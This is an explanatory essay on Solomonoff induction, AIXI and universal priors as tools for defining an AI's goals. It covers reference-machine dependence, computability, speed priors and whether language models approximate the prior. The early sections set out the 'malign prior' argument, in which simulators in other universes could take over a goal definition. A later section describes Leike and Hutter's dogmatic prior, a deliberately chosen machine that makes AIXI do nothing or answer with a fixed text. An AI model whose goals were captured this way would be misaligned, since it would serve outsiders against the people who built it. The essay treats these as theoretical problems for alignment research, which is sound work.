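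This is a good answer for an AI that already knows what it wants, but it's circular in a formal definition of a goal. To weigh a decision by how much is at stake, the AI needs to know what is valuable, which the definition is supposed to specify. A participant in an earlier discussion made the same point about AIs that learn their goals by watching people. Simulators could arrange for the AI to conclude that the "human" in front of it only looks human, was put there to mislead it, and has quite different values. The AI can't dismiss this on the grounds that human values matter more, because it hasn't learned them yet.

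Another suggestion was to exclude every hypothesis that involves a simulation. But that would require a formal definition of a simulation, and nobody in that discussion had one.

### Simulating a user of an uncomputable prior

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection in 2024. Nobody can compute the universal prior, so no universe that a program can simulate contains anyone who really uses it. The simulators can therefore affect the prior but can't find its users by searching through universes. They might find people who use a computable approximation, but it isn't clear that they can influence that approximation. A practical method would avoid slow programs, and simulating a whole universe until a civilisation evolves is extremely slow, so such a method would give the simulators little weight.

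Nostalgebraist also sees a problem with timing. To learn what a user of the prior will see, simulators have to simulate that user, who is running programs that include the simulators' own universe. A universe always runs slower inside a simulation than outside it, so the simulators see someone read their message only long after they sent it.

The main reply in the discussion was that the simulators could make good guesses about what users of the prior will do without an exact copy of them. Similarly, if a government asks ten experts for advice, one of them can guess how it will decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a replica of the government or of the other nine. Nostalgebraist answered that small errors can have large effects. For example, a very thin layer of air around an aeroplane's wing behaves differently from the rest, and an engineer who leaves it out gets the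 forces on the wing badly wrong. When the simulators make guesses about a system that includes them, a small error may change the whole result.

The reply shows only that approximate reasoning could be enough. But nostalgebraist's objection is weaker when the prior only defines a goal, because nobody has to use the prior. Someone only has to write down a formula that mentions it, which people in a computable universe can easily do, and the simulators can look for universes where someone has done so. They still have to predict that an AI will act on the formula, but they don't have to simulate anyone who can compute it. The timing problem is also smaller, because the file of scans is finite and the simulators could finish reproducing it before they sent anything.

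### What if the prior is right about simulations?

Wyeth used to reject the whole argument because the universal prior is supposed to be the best way to form beliefs. If it gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then perhaps we should too, and what looks like an attack is only a correct belief.

He partly changed his mind after conversations at a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer. It doesn't favor a robot over a cloud of dust as the source of its data, so data from a robot supports hypotheses that explain why the source is a robot, such as simulators who only care about decision-makers. But whatever makes predictions about our universe has to be a physical part of it, so we shouldn't be surprised that it has a body. Wyeth compares the mistake to arguing that since you could have been a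 rock, your ability to think shows that a thinking God made you.

A reviewer of Xu's post had blamed the same assumption. In the reviewer's story, wizards summon an enormously intelligent being to save their world. It soon understands their world's physics but can't explain why it is itself rather than a milkmaid or some water in the sea. Its best explanation is that someone is simulating the world for its benefit, so it sets out to please the simulators. The reviewer concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI could have this problem if it prefers simple explanations and treats its observations as coming from outside the world it models, so the problem doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff induction.

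For reference, though, it doesn't matter much whether the prior is right. If most copies of Alice really are simulated, a formula that weights each copy correctly will mostly refer to simulated ones, but the builder still meant the woman in the office. The AI's goal shouldn't be set by a copy in someone else's simulation just because most copies are simulated.

Even after changing his mind, Wyeth lists a lot of things that have to go right for the simulators:

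- Their universe has to be simple.
- Intelligent life has to evolve in it.
- This has to happen fairly early, since it may take many bits to specify a very late time.
- That life has to care a great deal about influencing other universes, which he thinks may be a philosophical mistake.
- It needs enough computing power to run the simulations.
- It may have to coordinate with rival simulators, who are hard for it to reason about.

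On the other side, the user's universe has to be computable and preferably simple, and the user has to be able to reason about the simulators. The argument may still hold if some conditions are unlikely, because a prior measured in bits penalizes unlikely things fairly lightly. But if each of the six conditions on the simulators independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance, together they add about 60 bits, which would be enough to reverse the simulators' 22-bit lead in the table.

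Xu thinks rivalry between simulators is less of an obstacle than it looks. If a hundred equally powerful civilisations want different things, they can agree that each will act with 1% probability, so each can expect a hundredth of the gains. Having to share the gains might be a problem for the simulators, but it doesn't help the builder, because one of the hundred would still take over the builder's goal.

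Wyeth also argues that the hypothesis that simulators exist loses weight over time, because they are expected to interfere just after important moments, and each such moment that passes normally makes their existence less likely. This happens slowly, so the hypothesis could influence a predictor for many years. Wei Dai thinks the weight needn't fall at all, because simulators can end a simulation soon after interfering and start a new one from an undisturbed copy of the present. Neither point applies to a definition based on a fixed file, since there are no later observations that could lower the hypothesis's weight.

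Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he isn't sure that the question matters for alignment. GreaterWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts, of which his is the most recent. None of the arguments on either side includes a calculation of the program lengths involved. His guess is reasonable for a predictor, whose later data can expose a lie. It's much less reassuring for someone who wants to fix an AI's goal permanently with one formula, because an advantage of a few dozen bits in program length could give strangers control of the goal, and nobody can estimate the lengths that precisely.

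Xu suggests that the builder could make the attack harder by using very precise historical data to choose the reference machine. Simulators would then have to reproduce our history in detail before they knew which version of the prior to target, and they would lose the advantage of concentrating on users whose machine suits them. However, Xu points out that a civilisation with enough computing power might reproduce the history anyway, and that simulators from different universes might cooperate to cover all the machines between them.

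## Does the referent depend on the programming language chosen?

In the example above, simulators took control of a definition because their program was 22 bits shorter than the alternative. Program length depends on the programming language, so in another language their program might have been the longer one. The constant in the invariance theorem, which is the length of an interpreter, does little harm in prediction, but it can determine what a definition refers to.

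### How a predictor absorbs the constant

Log loss scores a predictor on each bit by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that occurred. A probability of one half adds 1 to the loss, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers a predictor that is a weighted mixture of other predictors. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log₂ of that predictor's starting weight.

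Each machine's universal predictor includes every other machine's in its pool. If the interpreter takes 300 bits, using the less suitable language adds at most 300 bits of loss in total, which averages 0.0003 bits per prediction over a million predictions. Sterkenburg adds that for any two such predictors there are some sequences on which their probabilities never converge. But the bound holds on those sequences too, so neither predictor's total loss ever far exceeds the other's.

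More data also helps a definition exclude candidates that would have produced a different file. In the brain-scan example, the program that simulated the world was 390,000 bits shorter than the one that stored a copy. If an interpreter for either language takes 300 bits to write in the other, changing the language can alter the gap between two programs by at most 600 bits. That is too little to reverse the result or to make Alice's scans refer to Bob. The choice of language matters when two candidates would have produced the same file, because the gap between their programs then stays the same however long the file gets.

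### Two languages, two referents

Christiano's definition has candidates like these, since a program that simulates the whole universe can give Alice new inputs through either her computer screen or her optic nerves. The two versions of her might well give different answers after a year of thought.

Suppose one reference machine has a built-in instruction that helps describe light, and another has one that helps describe electrical signals. The program lengths in this example are invented.

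| Where the program inserts new inputs | Length on the "light" machine | Length on the "signal" machine |
|---|---|---|
| The computer screen | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| The optic nerves | 10,006 | 10,002 |

The first machine favours the screen by 64 to 1, and the second favours the optic nerves by 128 to 1. Neither program's length changes by more than nine bits between the two machines, far less than the invariance theorem allows.

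Another year of scans wouldn't distinguish the two programs, because both print the same scans for inputs that Alice really received. An experiment wouldn't distinguish them either. If somebody tampered with her screen to see how she reacted, the tampering would be an event in the universe that both programs simulate, and both would predict her reaction. The programs differ only on inputs that nobody ever gives her, and the definition uses those inputs.

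As with the distant diamond factory, the difference doesn't matter for prediction, but the definition has to pick out one of the alternatives. A margin of six or seven bits, less than one character of ordinary text, determines which one.

### A machine that controls the agent

The "light" and "signal" machines differ by accident, but a programming language can also be chosen deliberately to make AIXI behave badly. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any policy, including doing nothing.

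AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1. We can add to the ordinary universal mixture of environments a copy in which, if AIXI ever does anything, all its later rewards are zero. We give the copy ten times as much weight as the original. The result is still a universal prior, since every environment keeps some weight.

While AIXI does nothing, the original and the copy predict exactly the same observations, so the odds stay at 10 to 1. If AIXI acts, it expects a reward of zero with probability 10/11 and at most 1 with probability 1/11, so acting is worth at most about 0.09. AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as it expects inaction to bring an average reward above 0.1. It could discover that the threat is false only by acting, which it never does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gets the same effect by pairing each environment with its own threatening copy.

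This AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, so its beliefs look sound. But if it earns a reward for each bit it guesses correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. The prior doesn't need a very strange machine. According to Leike and Hutter, a machine with this prior can run ordinary programs using −log₂ of the threshold extra bits, rounded up, which is four bits for a threshold of 0.1.

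Their other construction makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions during a lifetime of m steps. The machine treats the first m bits of every program as a mask and uses it to flip some of AIXI's actions before the rest of the program receives them. All masks are equally likely, so the program receives a random sequence of actions whatever AIXI chooses, and every choice has the same expected reward. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and its designer has to know m in advance.

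Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure also depends on the programming language chosen. Under some universal priors, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can, and under others AIXI scores close to the minimum. Kosoy's test for a user's goals grew out of this measure and also counts bits, so its results depend on the language too.

The dogmatic trick also works on Christiano's definition. A machine could be built so that if a program starts with ten zeros, it runs the rest as an ordinary model of Alice. If the program starts with a 1, the machine does the same, except that it answers the builder's question with a fixed text. Every ordinary model then has an altered version that is nine bits shorter. Nobody ever asked the real Alice the question, so both versions fit the scans equally well, and the fixed text gets 512 times the weight of her reply. When used for prediction, this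 machine's total loss would never exceed the ordinary machine's by more than ten bits.

AIXI's designers can reduce the problem by making it explore more than its prior recommends, although Leike and Hutter point out that the best-known method takes actions that the agent expects to be very damaging or dangerous. This remedy isn't available for a definition, because exploring would mean putting the real Alice in front of an infinitely powerful computer.

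### Looking for a natural machine

Few people would choose a machine with a fixed answer built in, so perhaps a definition could require a natural machine. Müller tried to make that requirement precise in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010).

Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. His example starts with a string recording the results of a million coin flips. An ordinary machine gives that string a probability of about 2 to the minus one million. A contrived machine prints the whole string if its input is 0, so it gives the string a probability of at least one half. If the first bit is a 1, it runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program. The contrived machine can therefore imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one.

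To turn this into a measure, he considers a random walk among universal machines. Once a machine has read one random bit, it processes the remaining input as some other machine would, so the walk moves to that other machine, provided it is universal too. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, we could use those shares as weights to average the universal prior over all machines. Contrived machines would then get little weight.

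The walk never settles into fixed shares. Müller constructs an endless chain of machines in which each one leads to the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the chain may never come back. Some smaller collections of machines do have fixed shares, but somebody has to choose the collection, and Müller proves that this choice can't be unique. Applying the same reversible relabelling, such as swapping every 0 and 1, to all the outputs of any collection that works produces another collection that works equally well.

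Müller thinks every other attempt must fail for a similar reason. A string describes an object only under some encoding, and the mathematics doesn't single out one encoding as the right one. His example is a box of gas, where one person might list the particles' positions first and another their velocities. Saving Alice's scans in a different file format is the same kind of change. The theorem covers only his own method, and he argues for the general conclusion by analogy, though persuasively.

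A more modest requirement is that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. The requirement also doesn't exclude every bad machine. The machine that replaces Alice's reply with a fixed text passes if the question and the text are short enough, and the text "do nothing" is very short.

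A builder can avoid suspicion of rigging the choice by committing to a plain, widely used language before looking at any candidates. This seems a sensible precaution, but a six-bit margin between candidates would still be meaningless.

### When must two reasoners share a concept?

We could look for concepts that don't depend on the language, rather than for the right language. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two reasoners who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when one reasoner can be sure that its variable is a function of whatever variable the other uses. We have some reason to hope that it often can. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly divided the world into possible referents before they hear it.

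Suppose the reasoners are Alice and an AI, and they observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice's hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

For example, Alice knows that a coin comes up heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and considers both equally likely. X₁ and X₂ are separate batches of 1,000 tosses. Once she knows the bias, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. One bias gives about 300 heads per batch and the other about 700, so either batch reveals the bias almost with certainty, and redundancy holds approximately. With one toss in each batch, redundancy would fail badly, because a single toss only reduces the uncertainty about the bias from 1 bit to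 0.88 bits.

The AI may not have a variable for the bias. It might represent the coin's shape and the distribution of metal inside it, or use something that Alice has no word for. Wentworth and Lorell require only that the AI's variable also satisfies mediation, and they prove that it then determines Alice's. In the exact case, this follows because fixing the AI's variable makes the two batches independent, but the bias we read off the first batch must always equal the bias we read off the second. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing the AI's variable also fixes the bias.

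The converse also holds. The AI might use the complete record of either batch as its hidden variable, since nothing in that batch remains unknown once we have the record. For Alice's guarantee to cover both possibilities, each batch on its own must determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows for small errors. If mediation fails by a bits and redundancy by b bits, the AI's variable leaves at most a + 2b bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this bound for a coin that could have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Their variable is the median of a batch of flips, which in effect shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Two batches can have different medians if the coin is nearly fair, so redundancy fails by 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about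 the median.

This result doesn't depend on program length, so changing the programming language can't affect it as long as the predictions agree. If the data have a computable source, the predictions of universal predictors with different reference machines converge with probability one. This convergence isn't enough for reference on its own, but it can satisfy one of the conditions for a shared concept.

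### Ordering a drink by pointing

Wentworth and Lorell's post *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* applies the idea to program length. In the post, a customer and a bartender both reason by Solomonoff induction. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those", and the bartender brings what the customer expected, even though they have exchanged far too little information for either to learn the other's categories from examples.

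Each drink in the bar is a string of data. The inductors look for one shared string, Λ, that reproduces each drink's data when combined with a separate string of details for that drink. Mediation now means that Λ and all the details together form a description of the whole set that is almost as short as possible. Redundancy means that for each drink, Λ and some string of details form a description of that drink alone that is almost as short as possible. So Λ has to contain everything that any two of the drinks have in common, and nothing that any of them lacks. If the customer and the bartender each find such a string, a short program can convert either string into the other.

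With several kinds of drink, the two inductors also have to group the drinks in the same way. The post assumes that drinks in different groups share no information that would shorten a description, so only one grouping is possible. That is a strong assumption, since two cocktails may both contain gin. The post handles this by measuring description length given everything both inductors already know, which would include what gin is.

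If this works, it would help with the labeller problem. The groups come from the drinks themselves, so pointing once can select a group, and a few wrongly classified drinks would barely change its shared string. Similarly, an expert who mislabelled some imitations as diamonds wouldn't change what "diamond" refers to.

The result still depends on the reference machine. The theorem assumes that both inductors use the same one, and if they don't, a footnote adds the number of bits needed to simulate one machine on the other to the error. An error of 300 bits hardly matters when the shared string has a million bits, but it is far larger than the six-bit difference that decided whether new inputs reach Alice through her screen or her optic nerves.

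### What natural latents leave out

A reviewer of the post liked the mathematics but wanted a rigorous example of a natural latent for program length, or a proof that one exists. The reviewer suggested running a complicated program on long random strings and treating its outputs as the data, in which case the program would probably be a natural latent. Most sets of strings have no natural latent, because it requires that whatever any two strings share be present in all of them. Wentworth and Lorell likewise say that a natural latent may not exist even approximately. Their informal examples of natural latents include the temperature of a gas, which anyone can estimate from any small region of the gas.

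Nobody has proved that the things people value are natural latents. The reviewer thinks real categories depend partly on what the reasoner cares about. Someone with a nut allergy divides cakes into those with nuts and those without, although nuts are a tiny part of what there is to know about a cake. Human values may also involve variables that have no counterpart in an accurate model, as in Wentworth's own pointers problem.

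The guarantee is also narrower than a builder needs. It establishes that the AI's variable determines Alice's, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Alice and the AI still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The guarantee applies only to parts of the world that Alice and the AI divide in the same way and make the same predictions about. An AI that knows far more physics than Alice will often make different predictions.

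Natural latents seem better suited to defining kinds of thing than to picking out individuals. Alice's lasting traits might be a natural latent between her state on Monday and her state on Tuesday, since either state would reveal them. But a perfect simulation of Alice would have the same traits. To refer to the woman in the office and not the simulation, a definition would still need a locator, whose length depends on the programming language.

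## What would it take to compute or approximate these priors?

Choosing a programming language fixes the universal prior but doesn't provide a way to calculate it. A faster computer wouldn't help, because no program can make Solomonoff induction's predictions, however long it spends on each one.

### Every computable predictor misses something

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg presents it as a conflict between two reasonable demands on a universal predictor, that it should eventually learn every pattern a computer can generate and that a computer should be able to run it.

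The proof uses the contrary program described earlier, which always prints the bit to which a given computable predictor assigns the lower probability (or a 1 in a tie). The predictor never assigns a probability above one half to the next bit, so it never learns the sequence. Solomonoff induction does learn it, so no computable predictor can match Solomonoff induction.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and the sequence it builds can be very simple. After n bits containing k ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) of being 1. With no data, this is one half, so our sequence starts with a 1. The probability of another 1 is then 2/3, so we write a 0. That returns the probability to one half, so we write a 1 again. The sequence continues as 101010…, and even after a million bits Laplace's rule predicts it no better than a coin flip. A method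 that can detect alternation would learn this sequence, but it would have its own diagonal sequence.

### Some things are harder to approach than others

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, but a computer can approximate it more and more closely. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how closely a computer can approximate several versions of the prior.

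M(x), the prior probability of a string x, is the easiest quantity to approximate. We run all programs in parallel, and each time one finishes printing x, we add its weight to a running total. The total only goes up and approaches M(x). But we can't tell how far below M(x) it still is, because a program that has run for a year without printing anything may still print x.

Predictions are harder because each one is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and our estimates of both numbers keep rising. Suppose we have found programs with a total weight of 10 millionths that continue x with a 1, and programs with the same total weight that continue it with a 0. The estimated probability of a 1 is 50%. If we then find another 20 millionths for 0, the estimate falls to 10/40, or 25%. If we later find another 40 millionths for 1, it rises to 50/80, or about 63%. The estimates eventually settle on the right answer,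 but they can approach it from either side, and we can't tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter prove that the predictions are limit-computable but cannot be approximated from one side alone.

Some programs print x and then print nothing more. If we remove these from the prior, the result isn't even limit-computable, at least on some reference machines, because we would have to know which programs go on printing forever.

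Leike and Hutter think an ideal must be limit-computable to be useful as a guide to practice. Sterkenburg doubts that this is enough. Anyone who wants an actual prediction has to stop the calculation at some point and use the current estimate. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and fails on its own diagonal sequence. Otherwise, a computer could not have made the prediction. This seems right as an objection to calling the method universal, but it's a weaker objection to using an approximation, since the sequences on which the approximation fails may never come up in practice.

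AIXI has to plan as well as predict. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that it isn't computable on any reference machine. Their proof uses an environment that simulates AIXI and gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, but gives the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so AIXI would give it some weight from the start. After enough steps without reward, AIXI would expect so little from carrying on that even a small chance of the maximum reward would make it do something else. AIXI would then take an action that AIXI doesn't take, which is a contradiction.

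Planning adds another difficulty. If two actions are equally good, a finite calculation may be unable to confirm the tie, because further calculation could still reveal a difference. We can avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

The other difficulty comes from the usual definition of AIXI with an unlimited future, which only counts rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further rewards. An agent that knew this and followed the usual definition would choose the second action. On some reference machines, AIXI defined this way isn't limit-computable even with the margin ε. If we instead count every reward the agent receives, the version with the margin becomes limit-computable. A computer can then converge on the actions of a slightly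 modified and slightly suboptimal AIXI, though again we can't tell when it has converged.

### Limiting length and time

The simplest approximation is to run every program of at most l bits for at most t steps. Adding up the weights of those that print x gives a lower bound on M(x), which approaches the true value as both limits grow. There are about 2^l programs, so this takes about t × 2^l steps.

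AIXItl applies these limits to a whole agent. The ideal agent would take time t per decision and do at least as well as every other agent that takes time t. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that such an agent may not exist, and instead describes one that takes time t × 2^l. At each step, AIXItl runs all the programs within its limits and takes the action from the highest-rated program.

Each program estimates how much reward it will get, so AIXItl has to exclude programs whose estimates are too high. Before it starts, it searches through all proofs of up to L bits and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, this preparation takes time proportional to L² × 2^L. AIXItl is guaranteed to do at least as well as any program within the limits that has such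 a proof, but the guarantee doesn't cover programs without one, however good they are.

The factor 2^l doesn't depend on t, but it is enormous. If l is 100 bits and t is a single step, there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ programs to run. A machine that performs 10²¹ operations a second would need about 40 years to choose one action. Another ten bits would raise the time to about 41,000 years. Yet 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text, and a program couldn't read even that much in one step. In the earlier example of Alice's brain scans, the laws, the starting conditions and the locator took 10,000 bits, and the number of programs of that length has more than 3,000 digits.

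### Levin search

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a search method that doesn't need its limits set in advance. It applies to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a large number. It runs all programs at once, gives each program of ℓ bits a share of the time proportional to 2^(−ℓ), and checks every output. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, each program shorter than i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so short programs get more time and every program eventually gets as much as it needs.

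If some ℓ-bit program can find and check a solution in time t, Levin search takes at most about t × 2^ℓ. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives this bound. If the program needs one second, the bound is about twelve days for a 20-bit program and about 35,000 years for a 40-bit one. No other program can beat Levin search by more than a factor that depends on that program's length, but for any program long enough to be interesting, the factor is too large for Levin search to be practical.

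Hutter's method removes the multiplying factor. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* says that on large enough inputs, the method is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that provably solves the problem within a provable time. (The restriction to provable programs matters because some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, a faster one exists.) But the method has to search for the proofs, which adds a fixed number of steps that doubles with every extra bit of proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as a short sentence, the search alone takes more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Statements about large inputs leave out this exponential term because it doesn't grow with the input.

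We could use Levin search to look for a program that prints a given file, since we can check each candidate by running it. The search finds such programs roughly in order of ℓ + log₂ t, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and t is its running time, so it would find the shortest program later than one that is ten bits longer but a million times faster.

### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior builds in this trade-off by giving a weight of about 2^(−2ℓ)/t to a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps. QACI's penalty for running time has the same form. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a variant with a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t, in which doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

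The difference between these formulas can change which explanation wins. The table compares two invented programs that print the same data.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Universal prior | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and slow | 100 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁶⁰ | 2⁻¹⁶⁰ |
| Longer and fast | 130 | 2²⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ | 2⁻²⁸⁰ | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ |

The universal prior favours the slow program by about a billion to one. Schmidhuber's prior still favours it, by about a million to one, while the variant favours the fast program by about a thousand to one.

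Both speed priors come with guarantees if the source of the data is fast, meaning that the time it takes to produce n bits grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For a source without randomness, the earlier argument about halving still works. Suppose a 15-bit program produces n bits in n² steps. Under the variant, this program's weight never falls below 2⁻¹⁵/n², so the predictor makes at most 15 + 2 log₂ n mistakes, which is about 55 in the first million bits and 75 in the first billion. Solomonoff induction would make at most 15 in total. Filan and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes also grows only logarithmically under Schmidhuber's prior.

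The variant also has a guarantee for random sources. Its extra loss over n predictions, compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, grows no faster than about √(n log n), so the average extra loss per prediction shrinks to zero. Nobody has proved such a result for Schmidhuber's prior, and Filan and colleagues suspect that none holds. To reproduce a random sequence, a program has to store the random outcomes, so its length grows with the data, and Schmidhuber's prior penalizes every bit twice.

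A computer can calculate both speed priors to any accuracy, which it cannot do for the universal prior. The known method takes time exponential in the amount of data for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential for the variant, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. If the data come from a fast source, these times fall to polynomial and exponential respectively. The variant, which has the better guarantee, therefore takes much longer to compute, and Filan and colleagues point out that it is impractical even on the data it predicts well.

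The diagonal argument shows that no method can calculate either prior quickly in every case. If a fast program could, we could use it to build a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. That sequence would have a fast source, which contradicts the guarantee that the predictor makes few mistakes on such sequences. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence in such a class can't belong to the class, whether the class is everything computable or everything computable quickly.

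### An approximation that runs

To build an agent that runs on real hardware, researchers have to give up most of the hypotheses. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes the best-known example, Monte Carlo AIXI, and presents it as the first practical agent built from the theory of AIXI.

The agent replaces the universal prior with context-tree weighting, a data compression method. Each hypothesis is a tree that uses the last few bits to look up a probability for the next one. There are 458,330 possible trees that look back at most five bits, and the number grows very quickly with depth. But context-tree weighting averages over all the trees exactly, giving more weight to smaller ones, and the computation per bit grows only in proportion to the depth. Veness and colleagues extended the method so that the predictions also depend on the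 agent's actions.

Planning needs an approximation as well. With four possible actions and four possible observations at each step, the next ten steps could go about a trillion ways. Monte Carlo AIXI samples some of these at random, trying actions more often if they have done well so far.

Veness and colleagues say that the agent largely preserves AIXI's generality, which is fair in the sense that nobody has to tell it which game it is playing. It still averages over models and favors simple ones, but it leaves out nearly every program. A tree that looks back one bit learns 101010… at once, which Laplace's rule never does. No tree of any practical depth can learn the binary digits of π, although a short program prints them. The tree is also only a table of recent bits, so it contains nothing that resembles a world with people in it.

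### Training a network on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024) tried to train neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They generated data by running programs on a universal Turing machine, with limits on length and running time, and trained networks to predict each sequence one symbol at a time.

This can work in principle because training rewards predictions that match the frequencies in the data. In the earlier example, a 10-bit program prints zeros forever and a 15-bit program prints ten zeros followed by ones. If coin flips generate the programs, the shorter one comes up 32 times as often. Among training sequences that begin with ten zeros, 32 out of 33 therefore continue with another zero, and the network gets the best average score by giving zero a probability of 32/33. Solomonoff induction would give the same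 answer if these were the only two programs, and the network can learn to give it without searching through programs when it makes a prediction.

Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that such data can train networks to learn universal prediction strategies. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, outperformed the other types in these experiments. They did worse on sequences of unfamiliar lengths, which later work attributes to how the networks represented position.

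If a network is flexible enough and training finds the best possible settings, its predictions provably match the Bayesian mixture of the sources in its training data, weighted by how often each one occurs. Whether a real network comes close has to be tested by experiment. The mixture approximates the universal prior only if the training data came from random programs.

### Are language models approximations too?

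Language models learn from text that people wrote, so if perfect training turned one into a Bayesian mixture, its weights would reflect how common each kind of text is, not program length. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a language model approximates the universal prior.

Wan and Mei argue for the connection in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), noting that computable functions can approximate the uncomputable prior more and more closely. This is true of M(x), but a language model predicts the next symbol, and even the best approximations to the prior's next-symbol predictions can move away from the right values before they settle. A trained model is also a single fixed function, and a theorem about an endless series of improving estimates doesn't establish how good any one of them is.

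They also tested a prediction of the theory. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, models improved more after further training on examples they had predicted badly than on examples they had predicted well. The Solomonoff explanation is that badly predicted examples cause the largest Bayesian updates. But almost any learning method improves most where it has the most room to improve, so the result is only weak evidence for this explanation over others.

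Work from 2026 is divided on whether large language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they don't. Compression in Claude Shannon's sense exploits how often symbols and combinations of symbols occur, whereas Solomonoff induction looks for the program that produced them. The two differ on sequences such as the digits of π, which look random by every simple count but can be generated by a short program. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) finds Solomonoff induction useful as a starting point but says that it has no general mathematical equivalence to a Transformer, and that Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't automatically carry over.

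### How a small error can do a lot of damage

The most useful addition is a set of theorems about predictors that are nearly right. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, suppose that training leaves a predictor slightly worse than the ideal mixture, so that its expected total log loss is higher by η bits. They ask how much this costs on a particular source of data. (They drafted the proofs with AI tools, then checked and revised them.)

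If the source has complexity K, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most about K. For the approximate predictor, the bound is about

K + η × 2^K,

ignoring constant factors. Take η to be a thousandth of a bit. For a source with a complexity of 10 bits, the second term is about 1, which hardly matters. For 20 bits, it is about 1,000, and for 30 bits about a million.

Li and Teng prove that errors of this size can occur. If an opening string has probability 2⁻³⁰ under the ideal mixture, replacing the predictor's next million predictions after that string with coin flips raises the expected loss by less than a thousandth of a bit, because training would hardly ever produce the string. But on a source that always begins with that string, the predictor is then useless for a million steps.

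The extra squared error is at most about 0.69η on average, if we weight sources by how often they occur in training. So even an extremely good average score doesn't rule out very bad predictions on a rare source. A builder who knows in advance which rare cases matter can include more of them in the training data. If those cases make up 1% of the data, the η × 2^K term becomes roughly 100η.

The diagonal argument limits how far these results apply. If a computable predictor stayed within η bits of the universal mixture forever, Li and Teng's theorem would put a finite limit on its total error for every computable source, including its own diagonal sequence. But its error on that sequence is infinite. A real network can therefore meet the theorem's condition only over a fixed number of predictions.

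### Neth's dilemma

The two best-known problems with Solomonoff induction are that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language and that nobody can compute the prior. Defenders' standard answer to the first is that the predictions of different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and their standard answer to the second is that we can approximate the prior. Neth argues that these answers can't be used together, because computable approximations lack the convergence property that the first answer relies on.

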